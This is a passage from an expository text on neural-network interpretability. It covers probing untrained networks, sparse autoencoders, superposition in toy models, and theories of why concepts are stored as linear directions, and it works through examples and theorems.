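| Part of speech: untrained LSTM | 93.7% | 90.5% | 74.5% |
| Part of speech: trained language model | 96.7% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Finer tags: each word's most common tag | 71.6% | 68.3% | 62.3% |
| Finer tags: untrained LSTM | 85.4% | 77.0% | 60.9% |
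| Finer tags: trained language model | 93.0% | 90.1% | 83.9% |

The LSTM figures are for the first layer, and the trained model is the bidirectional one trained on 63 million sentences. When the probe was trained on all the labels, the untrained network's accuracy on parts of speech was within three points of the trained network's. A table of common tags already gives 89.9%, and random weights add almost four points, so a researcher who probed only the trained network might wrongly credit training with the full 96.7%.

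With 1% of the labels, however, the gap on parts of speech grew from 3 points to more than 20, and the untrained network did worse than the table. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes on untrained networks were memorising configurations of neighbouring words, which takes many examples. To check, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from the running vector. The untrained networks beat every trained one, which suggests that training made the exact words harder to recover while making the grammar easier to learn from a few examples.

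Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern with linear probes. Their baseline was an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3% on this baseline and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. On random tags, the probes scored 75.7% and 65.2% respectively, so the probe on ELMo was less able to rely on recognising the word.

Even so, the untrained network had a selectivity of 20.6. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activation vectors genuinely encode the concept. If so, the vectors can encode a concept even when the layers being probed are untrained. The word vectors in this baseline, however, came from the trained ELMo and already contained a good deal of information about grammar.

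Random layers can pass on such information because they preserve sums. If an activation vector is a sum of concept vectors, h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, multiplying it by a weight matrix W gives a₁Wf₁ + a₂Wf₂ + …. The concepts have new directions but the same values, and a new probe can read them as long as W keeps those directions distinct. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument and a small simulation with ReLUs to suggest that random networks may preserve structure already present in language.

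### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 units from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of each unit from the examples that activated it most strongly, then used the explanation to judge whether the right words had been marked in other passages. As a control, they replaced each word's vector in a trained model with fresh random noise, so that a word had a different vector every time it occurred.

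In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. In the 70-million-parameter model, random versions scored lower than trained ones, and this gap narrowed as the models grew. An autoencoder can therefore produce thousands of units with convincing explanations from an untrained network.

The explanations described different kinds of unit in random and trained models, though. One unit in a random model fired on "trainers", and another on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". Such units are easy to explain because each responds to a single token. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models but not in random ones. Only the trained models had units that responded to many different tokens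 and still matched their explanations well.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, random weights determined which inputs excited each unit, and training adjusted only the thresholds and the reconstruction. This is close to the random expansion described above. Of the other two versions, one fixed the reconstruction directions at random values, and the other kept them close to random starting points. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of explanations, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. For predicting known concepts from individual units, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

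So reading concepts accurately from an autoencoder's units is weak evidence that the network itself uses the autoencoder's directions. The weakness of this evidence does not show that the language model lacks organisation, because every version of the autoencoder received activation vectors from a trained model.

### Where random networks fall behind

Parts of speech fit the view that high dimensions make linear decoding easy, since knowing the word is usually enough to guess its part of speech. An Othello board fits much less well, because a disc's colour depends on every later move that flipped it. Even Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes read the board far less accurately from an untrained network than from the trained one. The untrained network preserves the list of moves, but a small probe cannot work out the board from that list.

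In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with "keys" rather than with the nearer noun. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, fitted linear probes to Pythia-410M at 19 checkpoints, from the first training step to step 143,000. One probe read the vector at the last word before the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. Always choosing the more common answer would be right 66.9% of the time. A baseline that used only the identity of that last word reached 84.7%, perhaps because each sentence had a noun of the opposite number between subject and verb, so a singular "cabinet" suggests a plural verb. The probe reached 93% after roughly 1,000 training steps. Its gain of about 8 percentage points over the baseline requires information beyond the last word's identity, and it appeared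 only with training.

With plenty of labels, probes on random networks and probes that memorise can thus reach most of the accuracy of probes on trained networks for concepts that depend mainly on which words are present. They fall behind when labels are scarce or when the concept depends on combining information from distant parts of the input. High dimensionality makes it easier for a linear probe to use what a network has learned to compute, but it does not replace that learning.

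The deflationary view does better at explaining the neurons. With random weights, nearly every neuron responds to a mixture of things, so a network starts out misaligned without any special pressure. But the view doesn't explain why training removes part of the mixing, as in Gurnee and colleagues' French neuron and the concept detectors that Bau and colleagues found in a trained layer.

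## The view that networks store more concepts than they have neurons

A network with random weights starts out with mixed neurons, and training cleans up only some of them. Superposition might explain why training leaves the others mixed, or mixes them further. A language model can use far more concepts than a layer has neurons, since every person, place and stock phrase in its training text may count as one. If each concept needed its own neuron, the layer could not store most of them. But only a small fraction of these concepts appears in any given sentence, so the layer can give them overlapping directions that seldom interfere with each other. On this account, single neurons look disordered because concepts share them, while the directions remain readable.

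### A network that has to choose what to store

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the idea on networks small enough to inspect completely. The input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one concept. Each number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into d numbers, with d smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

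h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of concept i, so h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its concept's strength. Wᵀ reads each concept by taking the dot product of h with the same direction, and b adds a constant to each reading. Training minimises the weighted error

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much a mistake about concept i costs. In a real network, a concept's importance would depend on how much it helps with the task.

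Without the ReLU, the best such network keeps the d most important concepts and drops the rest. Elhage and colleagues explain this by splitting the loss into two parts:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The left-hand sum is the error from dropping concepts, and the right-hand sum is the error from interference. Without the ReLU, overlaps of either sign add to the interference, and the gain from storing an extra concept never makes up for it. With the ReLU, when only one concept is present, a negative overlap pushes the reading of an absent concept below zero, and the ReLU resets it to zero, the correct value. A negative bias can also remove the effect of small positive overlaps by pushing those readings below zero.

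The simplest case has two concepts and one dimension. The network can keep one concept, with W = [1, 0], or store the second as the opposite of the first, with W = [1, −1]. Storing both works unless both concepts are present, in which case they cancel and the network misses both. Suppose that each concept is either 0 or 1 and is independently present with probability p, and that their importances are 1 and I, with I no greater than 1. If the network always reads a dropped concept as 0, the average error, weighted by importance, is I·p when it drops the second concept and (1 + I)p² when it stores both. Storing both is therefore better when p is below I/(1 + I), which is ½ for equally important concepts but only about 0.09 if the second is a tenth as important.

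Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern with graded strengths, and the best solution switched abruptly from one arrangement to the other at a certain sparsity. They also trained networks with 20 concepts and five dimensions, making each concept 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every concept was always present, the network stored only five. As concepts became rarer, it stored more of them, at first by placing less important ones in opposite pairs. The most important concepts had their own dimensions for the longest.

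### Five concepts in two dimensions

The network had two dimensions for storing five concepts. When all five were always present, it stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity, it stored four as two opposite pairs, and at 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

The pentagon is small enough to work out by hand. Call the concepts A to E, going round the figure. Their directions are 72 degrees apart, so neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.31 and all other pairs by cos 144° = −0.81. Let every direction have length 1 and every bias be −0.31:

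| Concept | First number in h | Second number in h | Reading if only A is present | Reading if A and B are present | Reading if A and C are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only A is present, the dot products are 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. The bias brings B and E down to zero, and the ReLU removes the negative values, so no interference remains. But the bias also lowers A's output from 1 to 0.69. Making each direction about 1.2 times as long and the bias −0.45 brings that output back to 1, and the pentagons in the models that Elhage and colleagues trained did lie slightly off the unit circle for this reason. Even then, a concept with a strength below 0.31 gives an output of zero.

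When A and C are both present, each lowers the other's dot product to 0.19, which the bias pushes below zero. B lies between them and gets 0.31 from each, enough to stay above zero. The network therefore misses A and C and falsely reports B. Neighbouring concepts don't cause this error, because A and B raise each other's dot product to 1.31 and the bias brings both back to exactly 1.

So the pentagon fails on half of the ten possible pairs, the non-neighbouring ones. The average error stays low because these pairs are rare. If each concept appears independently in 5% of inputs, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one concept and about 1% contain a non-neighbouring pair.

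The two middle columns show what a researcher would see by studying one number at a time. The first number in h is positive for A, B and E and negative for C and D. The second is high for B, lower for C, zero for A, and negative for D and E. Neither number matches a single concept, even though the five directions form a regular pentagon. Rotating the pentagon would change the mix of concepts in each number but leave every reading unchanged.

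A linear probe would do less well on the pentagon than the network's own readout. If the five concepts are independent and equally common, the best weighted sum plus a constant explains only two fifths of the variation in each. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the same effect for the opposite pair in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A linear readout explains half of the variation in each concept however rare the concepts are, while a ReLU readout explains about 95% if each is present 5% of the time. For deciding only whether a concept is present, though, a cut-off on the weighted sum is exactly as good as the ReLU, because the ReLU's output is positive whenever the sum exceeds the cut-off.

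The arrangement also depends on which concepts occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that concepts that always appeared together had directions at right angles where there was room, and concepts that never appeared together had opposite directions. In a network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten co-occurring concepts, the directions within each set were almost at right angles, so most of the overlap was between concepts from different sets. If real networks do the same, probes would have less interference than we would expect from the total number of concepts.

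### How many directions fit

At most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another in d dimensions, but far more can be nearly perpendicular when d is large. If we choose directions at random by setting each coordinate to +1/√d or −1/√d, the overlap between two of them is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.016 for vectors of 4,096 numbers. The chance that its size exceeds a limit μ is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). Since n directions form about n²/2 pairs, some choice of directions keeps every overlap below μ as long as n is less than exp(dμ²/4). With 4,096 dimensions and a limit of 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions. Doubling the number of dimensions squares that count, to roughly 780 million.

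However, small overlaps can add up. If k concepts are present, together they can shift the reading of another concept by as much as kμ. To keep every error below ε, overlaps must be below ε/k, so the number of dimensions needed grows with the square of k. In the example, 4,096 dimensions are enough to read any five concepts out of 28,000 with errors below 0.5, but reading any ten with the same guarantee takes 16,384 dimensions.

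Garg and colleagues used this construction to show how many dimensions are enough. They also proved that no other choice of concept vectors and probes can do much better:

| How each concept is read | Dimensions that are enough | Dimensions that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| By its own weighted sum | about k² log n | about (k²/log k) log(n/k) |
| By a suitable nonlinear method | about k log(n/k) | – |

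These expressions leave out constant factors and the dependence on the allowed error, and k must be small compared with n. The nonlinear method in the second row is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. Of all the lists of concept strengths that would produce the observed h, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. The number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in both cases. But linear reading needs nearly k² dimensions where the nonlinear method needs k, so it works much less well when many concepts are active at once.

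The proof of the lower limit starts from a table of dot products, with one row for each probe and one column for each concept vector. The probes read accurately only if the diagonal entries are close to 1 and all others are close to 0. Such a table must have a high rank, but its rank cannot exceed d, the number of dimensions. So if d is too small, every large group of concepts contains a pair that interfere. A theorem about graphs then shows that some probe responds too strongly to at least 2k other concepts. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so when these k concepts are present together, the probe's error is larger than allowed.

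The concept vectors themselves may still overlap. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case by adding one large shared vector to all the concept vectors and a different one to all the probes. The concept vectors then all point in almost the same direction, but the probes still recover every concept. If the vectors must all have lengths close to 1, different concepts need nearly perpendicular directions.

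For yes-or-no concepts, Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower limit even if a constant and a ReLU follow the weighted sum. This is compatible with the toy model, in which the ReLU made packing worthwhile. The theorem requires correct readings for *every* combination of up to k concepts, while the toy network minimises its average error and can fail on A and C. Average interference is also much smaller than the worst case. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, ten present concepts typically shift another reading by about 0.05.

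The bounds show that a layer could hold very many linearly readable concepts, but they do not show that any layer does. Nobody has a full list of the concepts in a trained language model, so neither n nor k has a reliable value.

### Privileged axes and shared computation

The pentagon is an arrangement of directions in a space with no special axes, such as the residual stream. It would not work in a layer of ReLU neurons, because a ReLU would turn D's two negative numbers into zeros, making D look the same as an empty input. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU in the middle, h = ReLU(Wx), on ten concepts and five neurons.

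In these networks, when each concept was present at least half the time, every neuron stood for one concept. When concepts were rarer, the three most important each had their own neuron. Three others shared the remaining two neurons, with one concept switching on both and the other two switching on one each. When concepts were rarest, each had its own pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so every neuron helped represent four concepts.

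Elhage and colleagues point out a weakness in this experiment. The network's task is to copy its input, and the ReLU in the middle only makes that harder. When the neurons have a bias, training makes it positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where the ReLU leaves values unchanged. A nonlinearity makes the axes special only if it helps the network do its task.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a network trained to compute the absolute values of 100 concepts with 40 neurons, a task that requires a nonlinear hidden layer. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a dedicated circuit needs two neurons per concept, so 40 neurons could serve only 20 concepts this way. When each concept was present in at least 30% of inputs, every neuron served one concept. At 1%, some neurons served one concept and others served several, and those serving one tended to serve the most important concepts. At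 0.1%, every neuron served several concepts.

Many of the mixed neurons had one large weight and several small ones, so their strongest activations came almost entirely from one concept, and the other concepts showed up only in weaker activations. The language-model neuron whose top examples were mostly German words beginning with "Schönhe" had the same pattern.

One circuit in these networks shows how neurons can compute for two concepts at once. A neuron receives one concept with weight 2 and another with weight −½, then passes its value to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. Each concept reaches its own output at full size. The second concept leaks into the first one's output at a quarter of its size, but the first leaks into the second's at four times its size. Another neuron strongly inhibits the second output whenever this larger leak would occur, and the output ReLU sets the resulting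 negative value to zero.

The number of concepts a layer can store in shared neurons grows exponentially with its width, but the number of combinations of concepts it can compute grows much more slowly. Shi and colleagues review a proof by Adler and Shavit about networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of combinations such as "French and a question". With a fixed number of layers and a fixed precision for each weight, the number of combinations can grow only about as fast as the square of the layer's width, because the weights have to specify which combinations to compute and a layer has only roughly that many weights.

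Whether training finds such circuits depends on details of the task. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 rare concepts. The network did better than one that handled 50 concepts perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to be computing in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues later showed that the training target also included a linear mixture of the inputs, and that the advantage vanished without this mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that a network trained on the corrected task with squared error handled half of the concepts and ignored the rest, so a shortage of neurons was not enough by itself to make them mixed. When they instead penalised the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more heavily, the network learned a shared code in which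 each concept used five to seven neurons and each neuron handled ten to twelve concepts.

### Other reasons for mixed neurons

Neurons can also be mixed when a network has enough of them for all its concepts, as in the French-and-questions network. Two concepts at right angles do not interfere, but they look mixed if their directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by overlap between concept directions, so concepts at right angles do not count, however mixed the coordinates look. Misalignment between concept directions and axes is enough to explain mixed coordinates in the residual stream, whose axes are not special. It explains mixed neurons less well, because the ReLU experiments show that a useful nonlinearity can align common concepts with the axes.

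Neurons can also become mixed by chance. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every concept to have its own. Because the initial weights are random, each concept starts with one neuron that responds to it slightly more than the others do. If training favours sparse activations, that neuron tends to become the only one that represents the concept. If the same neuron starts out responding most to two concepts, it may end up representing both.

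The probability that two concepts are both most strongly linked to the same one of d neurons is 1/d. They can keep sharing that neuron if one raises its activation and the other lowers it, which happens about half the time, so n concepts should produce roughly n²/4d mixed neurons. For 256 concepts, that is 64 mixed neurons in a network of 256 neurons, but only four in a network of 4,096. Simulations matched the formula fairly well, but each input contained exactly one concept, so sharing a neuron never caused an error. Concepts that often occur together would interfere with each other, and training might then separate them.

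Lecomte and colleagues present this mechanism as compatible with superposition, but it calls for a different remedy. Adding neurons reduces accidental sharing, whereas a network that must fit in more concepts than it has neurons may use the extra neurons for concepts it had previously dropped.

Marshall and Kirchner's coding argument also implies mixed neurons, because a network that has to withstand noise spreads each input over several of them. This redundancy stores concepts more safely but takes up space that superposition would use to store more of them. Marshall and Kirchner found signs of both. They calculated that an ideal code for the inputs in Elhage and colleagues' toy model needs about 1 − S dimensions per concept, and the trained networks came close to this except where they settled into especially robust arrangements such as opposite pairs. In image networks trained with more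 dropout, the activation vectors varied mainly along fewer directions, as expected from a more redundant code.

Some neurons may also look more mixed than they are. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier studies did not check whether the concepts that activate a neuron share a word. A neuron that fires for river banks and savings banks may just be responding to the word "bank".

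Evidence from trained networks fits superposition reasonably well without ruling out the alternatives. The toy models predict that common, important concepts get their own neurons while rare concepts share them. This matches Gurnee and colleagues' findings of a dedicated neuron for French and shared neurons for "social security". In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of mixed neurons rises with depth, and Elhage and colleagues suggest this is because later layers detect rarer things.

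A less direct test looks at how a model's loss changes with its width, d. If the model packs concepts into roughly random directions, the average squared overlap between two directions is 1/d, and the part of the loss that comes from interference should also fall as 1/d. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted openly available language models and found that the loss fell as 1/d^0.91, close to the prediction. Other explanations could produce a similar exponent, so the fit does not show that interference causes the loss.

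### What the toy model takes for granted

Superposition explains why concept directions don't line up with neurons, but not why concepts are stored as directions at all. Elhage and colleagues built h = Wx into the toy model, so each concept adds a fixed vector in proportion to its strength, whatever else is present. Training could change the vectors but not this form of storage. The pentagon is therefore no evidence that a language model would represent "French" by the same vector in a statement and in a question. Elhage and colleagues also argue that linear storage suits neural networks, but those arguments don't rely on the experiments.

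The network in the toy model also receives ready-made concepts as input and learns to reproduce them. A language model has to extract its concepts from text, and the toy model does not show which ones it will extract. For example, a shortage of neurons does not explain why the Othello network had a direction for a disc's owner but not for its colour.

The need to save space does not favour linear reading either. By the bounds above, when many concepts are present, a network would need far fewer dimensions if its later layers could recover concepts nonlinearly. If saving space were all that mattered, we should expect codes that linear probes read badly.

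## The view that later layers can only read weighted sums

Nonlinear codes save space, but a network also has to use what it stores, and almost every use begins with a weighted sum. If a concept has its own direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it with the right weights. With most other arrangements, the network needs extra neurons to decode the concept first. On this view, linear probes succeed because later layers read activation vectors the same way probes do.

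### How the rest of the network reads a vector

A neuron in the next layer computes its preactivation as w·h + b, the same formula a linear probe uses. If some weighted sum of h gives the amount of French, that neuron can respond to French in one step. Elhage and colleagues point out that a network could not pick out a nonlinearly stored concept in a single step, and that weighted sums make up the vast majority of a network's arithmetic.

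A transformer also uses attention to move information from one token's position to another. The vector that arrives at position i is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ M hⱼ

where hⱼ is the vector at position j, aᵢⱼ is the weight on that position, and M is a fixed matrix that researchers call the OV circuit. The network computes the weights nonlinearly, but then it only adds up the vectors. Suppose that French has the direction f, with a strength of 2 at one position and 0 at another, and that the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The result contains French with a strength of 1.4 along the direction Mf.

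The unembedding gives each possible next token t the score uₜ·h, where uₜ is that token's vector. Adding λf to h changes the score by λ(uₜ·f), whatever else h contains.

Linear reading neither favors nor discourages lining concepts up with single neurons, because a later neuron can average two neurons with the weights (½, ½, 0) as easily as it can read one with (1, 0, 0).

### What a nonlinear code would cost

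Elhage and colleagues give an example of a code that saves space but is awkward to read. It packs two numbers between 0 and 1, x and y, into a single number:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z

The brackets mean rounding down. If Z is 10, the code keeps the first decimal digit of x and appends the digits of y, so x = 0.7 and y = 0.4 become 0.74. When x and y are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear probe on t can explain 98% of the variation in x but only 1% of the variation in y.

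A ReLU network cannot produce the sudden jumps in this formula, but it can approximate them with steep straight segments. Elhage and colleagues found that even a crude version, with Z = 3 and segments 0.1 wide, had a smaller average error than storing only x, only y or their average.

Problems arise when the network has to use y. As t goes from 0 to 1, y climbs from 0 to 1 ten times and drops back nine times. Reproducing those drops takes about 18 ReLU neurons, and a small error in t becomes ten times as large in y. Attention adds another problem because it averages vectors. The equal-weight average of 0.74 and 0.25 is 0.495, which unpacks to y = 0.95, although the two values of y were 0.4 and 0.5. If x and y had separate directions, the average would be correct for both.

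For such reasons, Elhage and colleagues suspect that networks seldom rely on nonlinear codes, but they present this as an intuition. Lee and colleagues trace one of the earliest versions of the explanation to a 2023 note by Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who proposed that networks may prefer to retrieve information "cheaply". Lee and colleagues consider the idea largely speculative. The note appeared in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of informal research notes from the AI developer Anthropic. The collection also describes the linear representation hypothesis as common but not known to be true.

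The intuition led to one risky prediction, Olah's argument that the Othello network might have linear directions for concepts other than black and white. Nanda later found the network's directions for "mine" and "yours". This discovery supports the expectation that networks store concepts linearly, but other explanations of linearity would have led to the same prediction.

### The Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem

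Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, turn the informal argument into a theorem. It concerns concepts that they call *communicable*, which must meet two conditions. The same value of the concept has to occur in at least two contexts, where a context is a text and a position in it. "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower", for example, both express France. There must also be one fixed weighted sum of the token scores that gives the concept's value in every context:

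φ·(U h(c)) = g(f(c)) for every context c

Here h(c) is the activation vector in context c, U is the unembedding matrix, and φ holds one weight per token. The concept's value is f(c), and g turns that value into a number. For a concept that attention reads, the matrix M replaces U.

According to the theorem, every communicable concept has a subspace that is the same in all contexts and contains everything in h(c) relevant to the concept. A subspace is a line or plane through the origin, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Saurez and colleagues argue that for a yes-or-no concept this subspace is a line, so the concept has a single direction.

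Because U is linear, the proof can combine φ and U into one probe vector, w = Uᵀφ, and the condition becomes w·h(c) = g(f(c)). If the concept has the same value in two contexts, then w·(h(c₁) − h(c₂)) = 0, so h(c₁) and h(c₂) can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The information that the reader uses lies along w.

The argument still holds when a transformer normalises a vector before reading it, as many do. The transformer subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and rescales each coordinate by a learned factor. Saurez and colleagues show that normalisation turns a concept's fixed direction into another fixed direction, and that only the concept's strength varies as the standard deviation changes between contexts. The one exception is a direction whose coordinates are all equal, because subtracting the average removes it.

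### What the theorem assumes

The definition of a communicable concept already contains most of the theorem's conclusion. It requires that one fixed weighted sum can read the concept in every context, and the conclusion is that one fixed direction is enough to read it. The theorem therefore describes the form a concept takes if later layers decode it linearly, but it does not show that they must decode it this way.

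A weighted sum can read a concept exactly even if the concept doesn't add the same vector in every context. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, a and a × b, where a and b are each 0 or 1. The weights (1, 0) always read a exactly, but switching a on adds (1, 0) when b is 0 and (1, 1) when b is 1, so the parallelism is only 0.71. According to the proof, each activation vector can be divided in only one way into a part for the concept and a part for everything else. In this example, however, (1, 1) could be (1, 0) for the concept plus (0, 1) for the rest, or it could belong entirely to the concept, and both divisions meet the proof's requirements.

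Saurez and colleagues give a separate argument for why a language model would decode concepts linearly. A model may have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens but activation vectors of only about 4,000 numbers, so the tokens' vectors cannot all be at right angles. They argue that tokens must therefore share concept directions. If the vectors for "dog" and "cat" both contain a direction for "mammal", the unembedding reads "mammal" linearly whenever it scores either word.

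This is a plausible account of concepts that many tokens share, but the shortage of dimensions does not force tokens to share them. Saurez and colleagues compare shared concepts only with giving each token its own dimension. By the packing bound in the discussion of superposition, 4,000 dimensions can also hold 50,000 directions that overlap by less than 0.11, without any shared concepts.

Later layers can also decode a concept in two steps. The first section described a pair of neurons that no linear probe can use to read a: n1 is 1 when exactly one of a and b is present, and n2 is 1 whenever b is present. A single further neuron solves the problem, because

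a = n1 + n2 − 2·ReLU(n1 + n2 − 1)

In a transformer, the residual stream can carry n1 + n2 forward while the extra neuron subtracts the correction. After that, a has a direction, and any later layer can read it. This example takes little computation to decode, unlike the packed numbers. The architecture therefore allows nonlinear codes, but the computation needed to decode them varies.

Attention also lets later layers read more than weighted sums. It sets the weights aᵢⱼ by multiplying readings from one position by readings from another, and a product of readings is not a weighted sum. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that concepts used in this way may not have an invariant subspace.

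### Whether a word points to its own concept

If the same direction carries a concept in every context, the vector for the word "France" should point roughly the same way as the vector for a description of France. Saurez and colleagues tested this on the outputs of attention heads, the units in a layer that each perform attention separately. They took the vector for each class name, subtracted the average over all class names, and assigned each example to the class whose vector gave the largest projection. This method needs no labelled examples. For comparison, they classified the same examples by the class name to which the model gave the highest probability as a continuation.

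| Task, with six classes | Llama 3 8B: best head | Llama 3 8B: model's output | GPT-2 small: best head | GPT-2 small: model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 84.2% | 99.7% | 25.4% | 35.3% |
| Languages | 89.1% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 15.7% |
| Emotions | 52.4% | 68.4% | 17.4% | 49.8% |

Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The Llama results are better evidence than the theorem for a direction shared across contexts, though they come from the best of many heads. GPT-2 small has the same kinds of linear interface, but its best head did no better than guessing on emotions, even though the model's output was right about half the time. Information about a concept can evidently reach the output even when the class names don't provide a usable direction.

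A match between words and descriptions is also weak evidence for the architectural argument, since training or the structure of the text could produce it too. Changing how the network reads its vectors tests the argument more directly.

### Division modulo 97

Saurez and colleagues ran such a test on division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is equivalent to 1.

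Earlier researchers had found that transformers trained on modular arithmetic arrange the numbers in a circle, so that addition becomes rotation. A circle can also work for division, because every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5 modulo 97, and dividing one power by another subtracts their exponents.

A linear readout also works when activations lie on a circle. If each possible answer has an output vector pointing to its own place on the circle, the correct answer's vector has the largest dot product with the activation vector. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) lists circles among the structures found in small networks. Whether circles count as linear depends on the definition. Olah concedes in *What is a Linear Representation?* that his team's earlier writing on the subject was unclear.

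In the experiment, a two-layer transformer had a small nonlinear network, or head, in place of the usual linear unembedding. Saurez and colleagues trained a linear probe on the same activation vectors that the head received, without letting the probe's training alter the transformer. The head reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, but the probe reached only about 20%. Guessing would give 1%, so the vectors still contained some linearly readable information about the answer. The transformer's vectors for the numbers were scattered, with no sign of a circle.

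Runs with other random starting weights sometimes did produce a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs.

Saurez and colleagues present the result as evidence against a 2024 theory by Jiang and colleagues, which attributes linear structure to the training objective and gradient descent. The runs without a circle contradict the broad claim that training produces linear structure whatever the architecture. But Lee and colleagues point out that the theory's model has a linear unembedding from the start, so Jiang and colleagues' proof doesn't cover networks with a nonlinear head. The runs with a circle show that linear structure can form without a linear head.

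It is harder to conclude that a linear head *causes* the circle. A linear head with 95% accuracy would itself be a linear probe with 95% accuracy, so the answer would have to be linearly readable at that layer. Comparing how often the numbers form a circle with each kind of head would be informative, but Saurez and colleagues report neither this comparison nor the number of runs.

The nonlinear head also acts as an extra layer, so the probed vectors are in much the same position as vectors in the middle of an ordinary transformer. If they can hold a nonlinear code in the division network, the architecture does not prevent the middle layers of a language model from doing so. Yet Lee and colleagues report that studies of language models usually find the clearest linear structure in those middle layers, and the linear unembedding alone cannot explain that pattern.

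The experiment, published as a preprint, covers one small task, and its network differs from a language model in how many components read the stored information. The division network had to deliver one answer to one head, which could learn to decode whatever code it received. In a language model, thousands of neurons and many attention heads may read the same vector. Unless one layer decodes a nonlinearly stored concept for all of them, each has to work around the code separately, so the pressure towards linear storage could be much stronger than in the division network.

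## The view that the training objective aligns concept directions

The training task itself could also push a network to store concepts linearly. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that learning to predict the next token tends to make the step from "king" to "queen" parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". They attribute this to the loss and to gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers by small amounts to lower the loss.

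### From vectors to probabilities

For a text x, a language model computes a last activation vector f(x). Every token y in the vocabulary also has its own vector g(y), which is one row of the unembedding. The model's probability for y is

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. This formula is the softmax. Training minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −log p(y|x) over the tokens that actually came next. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows x.

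Dividing one probability by another cancels the sum, so

log [p(queen|x) / p(king|x)] = f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king))

The left-hand side is the log-odds of "queen" against "king", which is 0 when the two are equally likely. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of f(x), so a linear probe for "queen rather than king" exists at the last layer of every such model, even an untrained one. We still need to explain why the same direction should also distinguish "woman" from "man".

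### A model of hidden concepts

Jiang and colleagues assume that a set of yes-or-no concepts underlies every text. The next token determines the values of all these concepts, and each combination of values has its own token. A context may determine only some of the values. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the person is royal but leaves the gender open. The probability of the next token depends only on the values that the context determines.

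Two tokens that differ in a single concept, such as "king" and "queen", form a counterfactual pair. Jiang and colleagues call a concept linear if the difference between the two token vectors points in the same direction for every pair that differs in that concept, though its length may vary. The same definition applies to contexts that differ in a single concept. If the token differences and context differences point in the same direction, the concept has a "matched" representation.

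### Contexts that leave the concept open

Suppose that the odds of female to male are 3 to 2 in every context that leaves gender open. The log-odds are then log 1.5, or about 0.41, and a well-trained model satisfies

f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king)) = 0.41

f(x)·(g(woman) − g(man)) = 0.41

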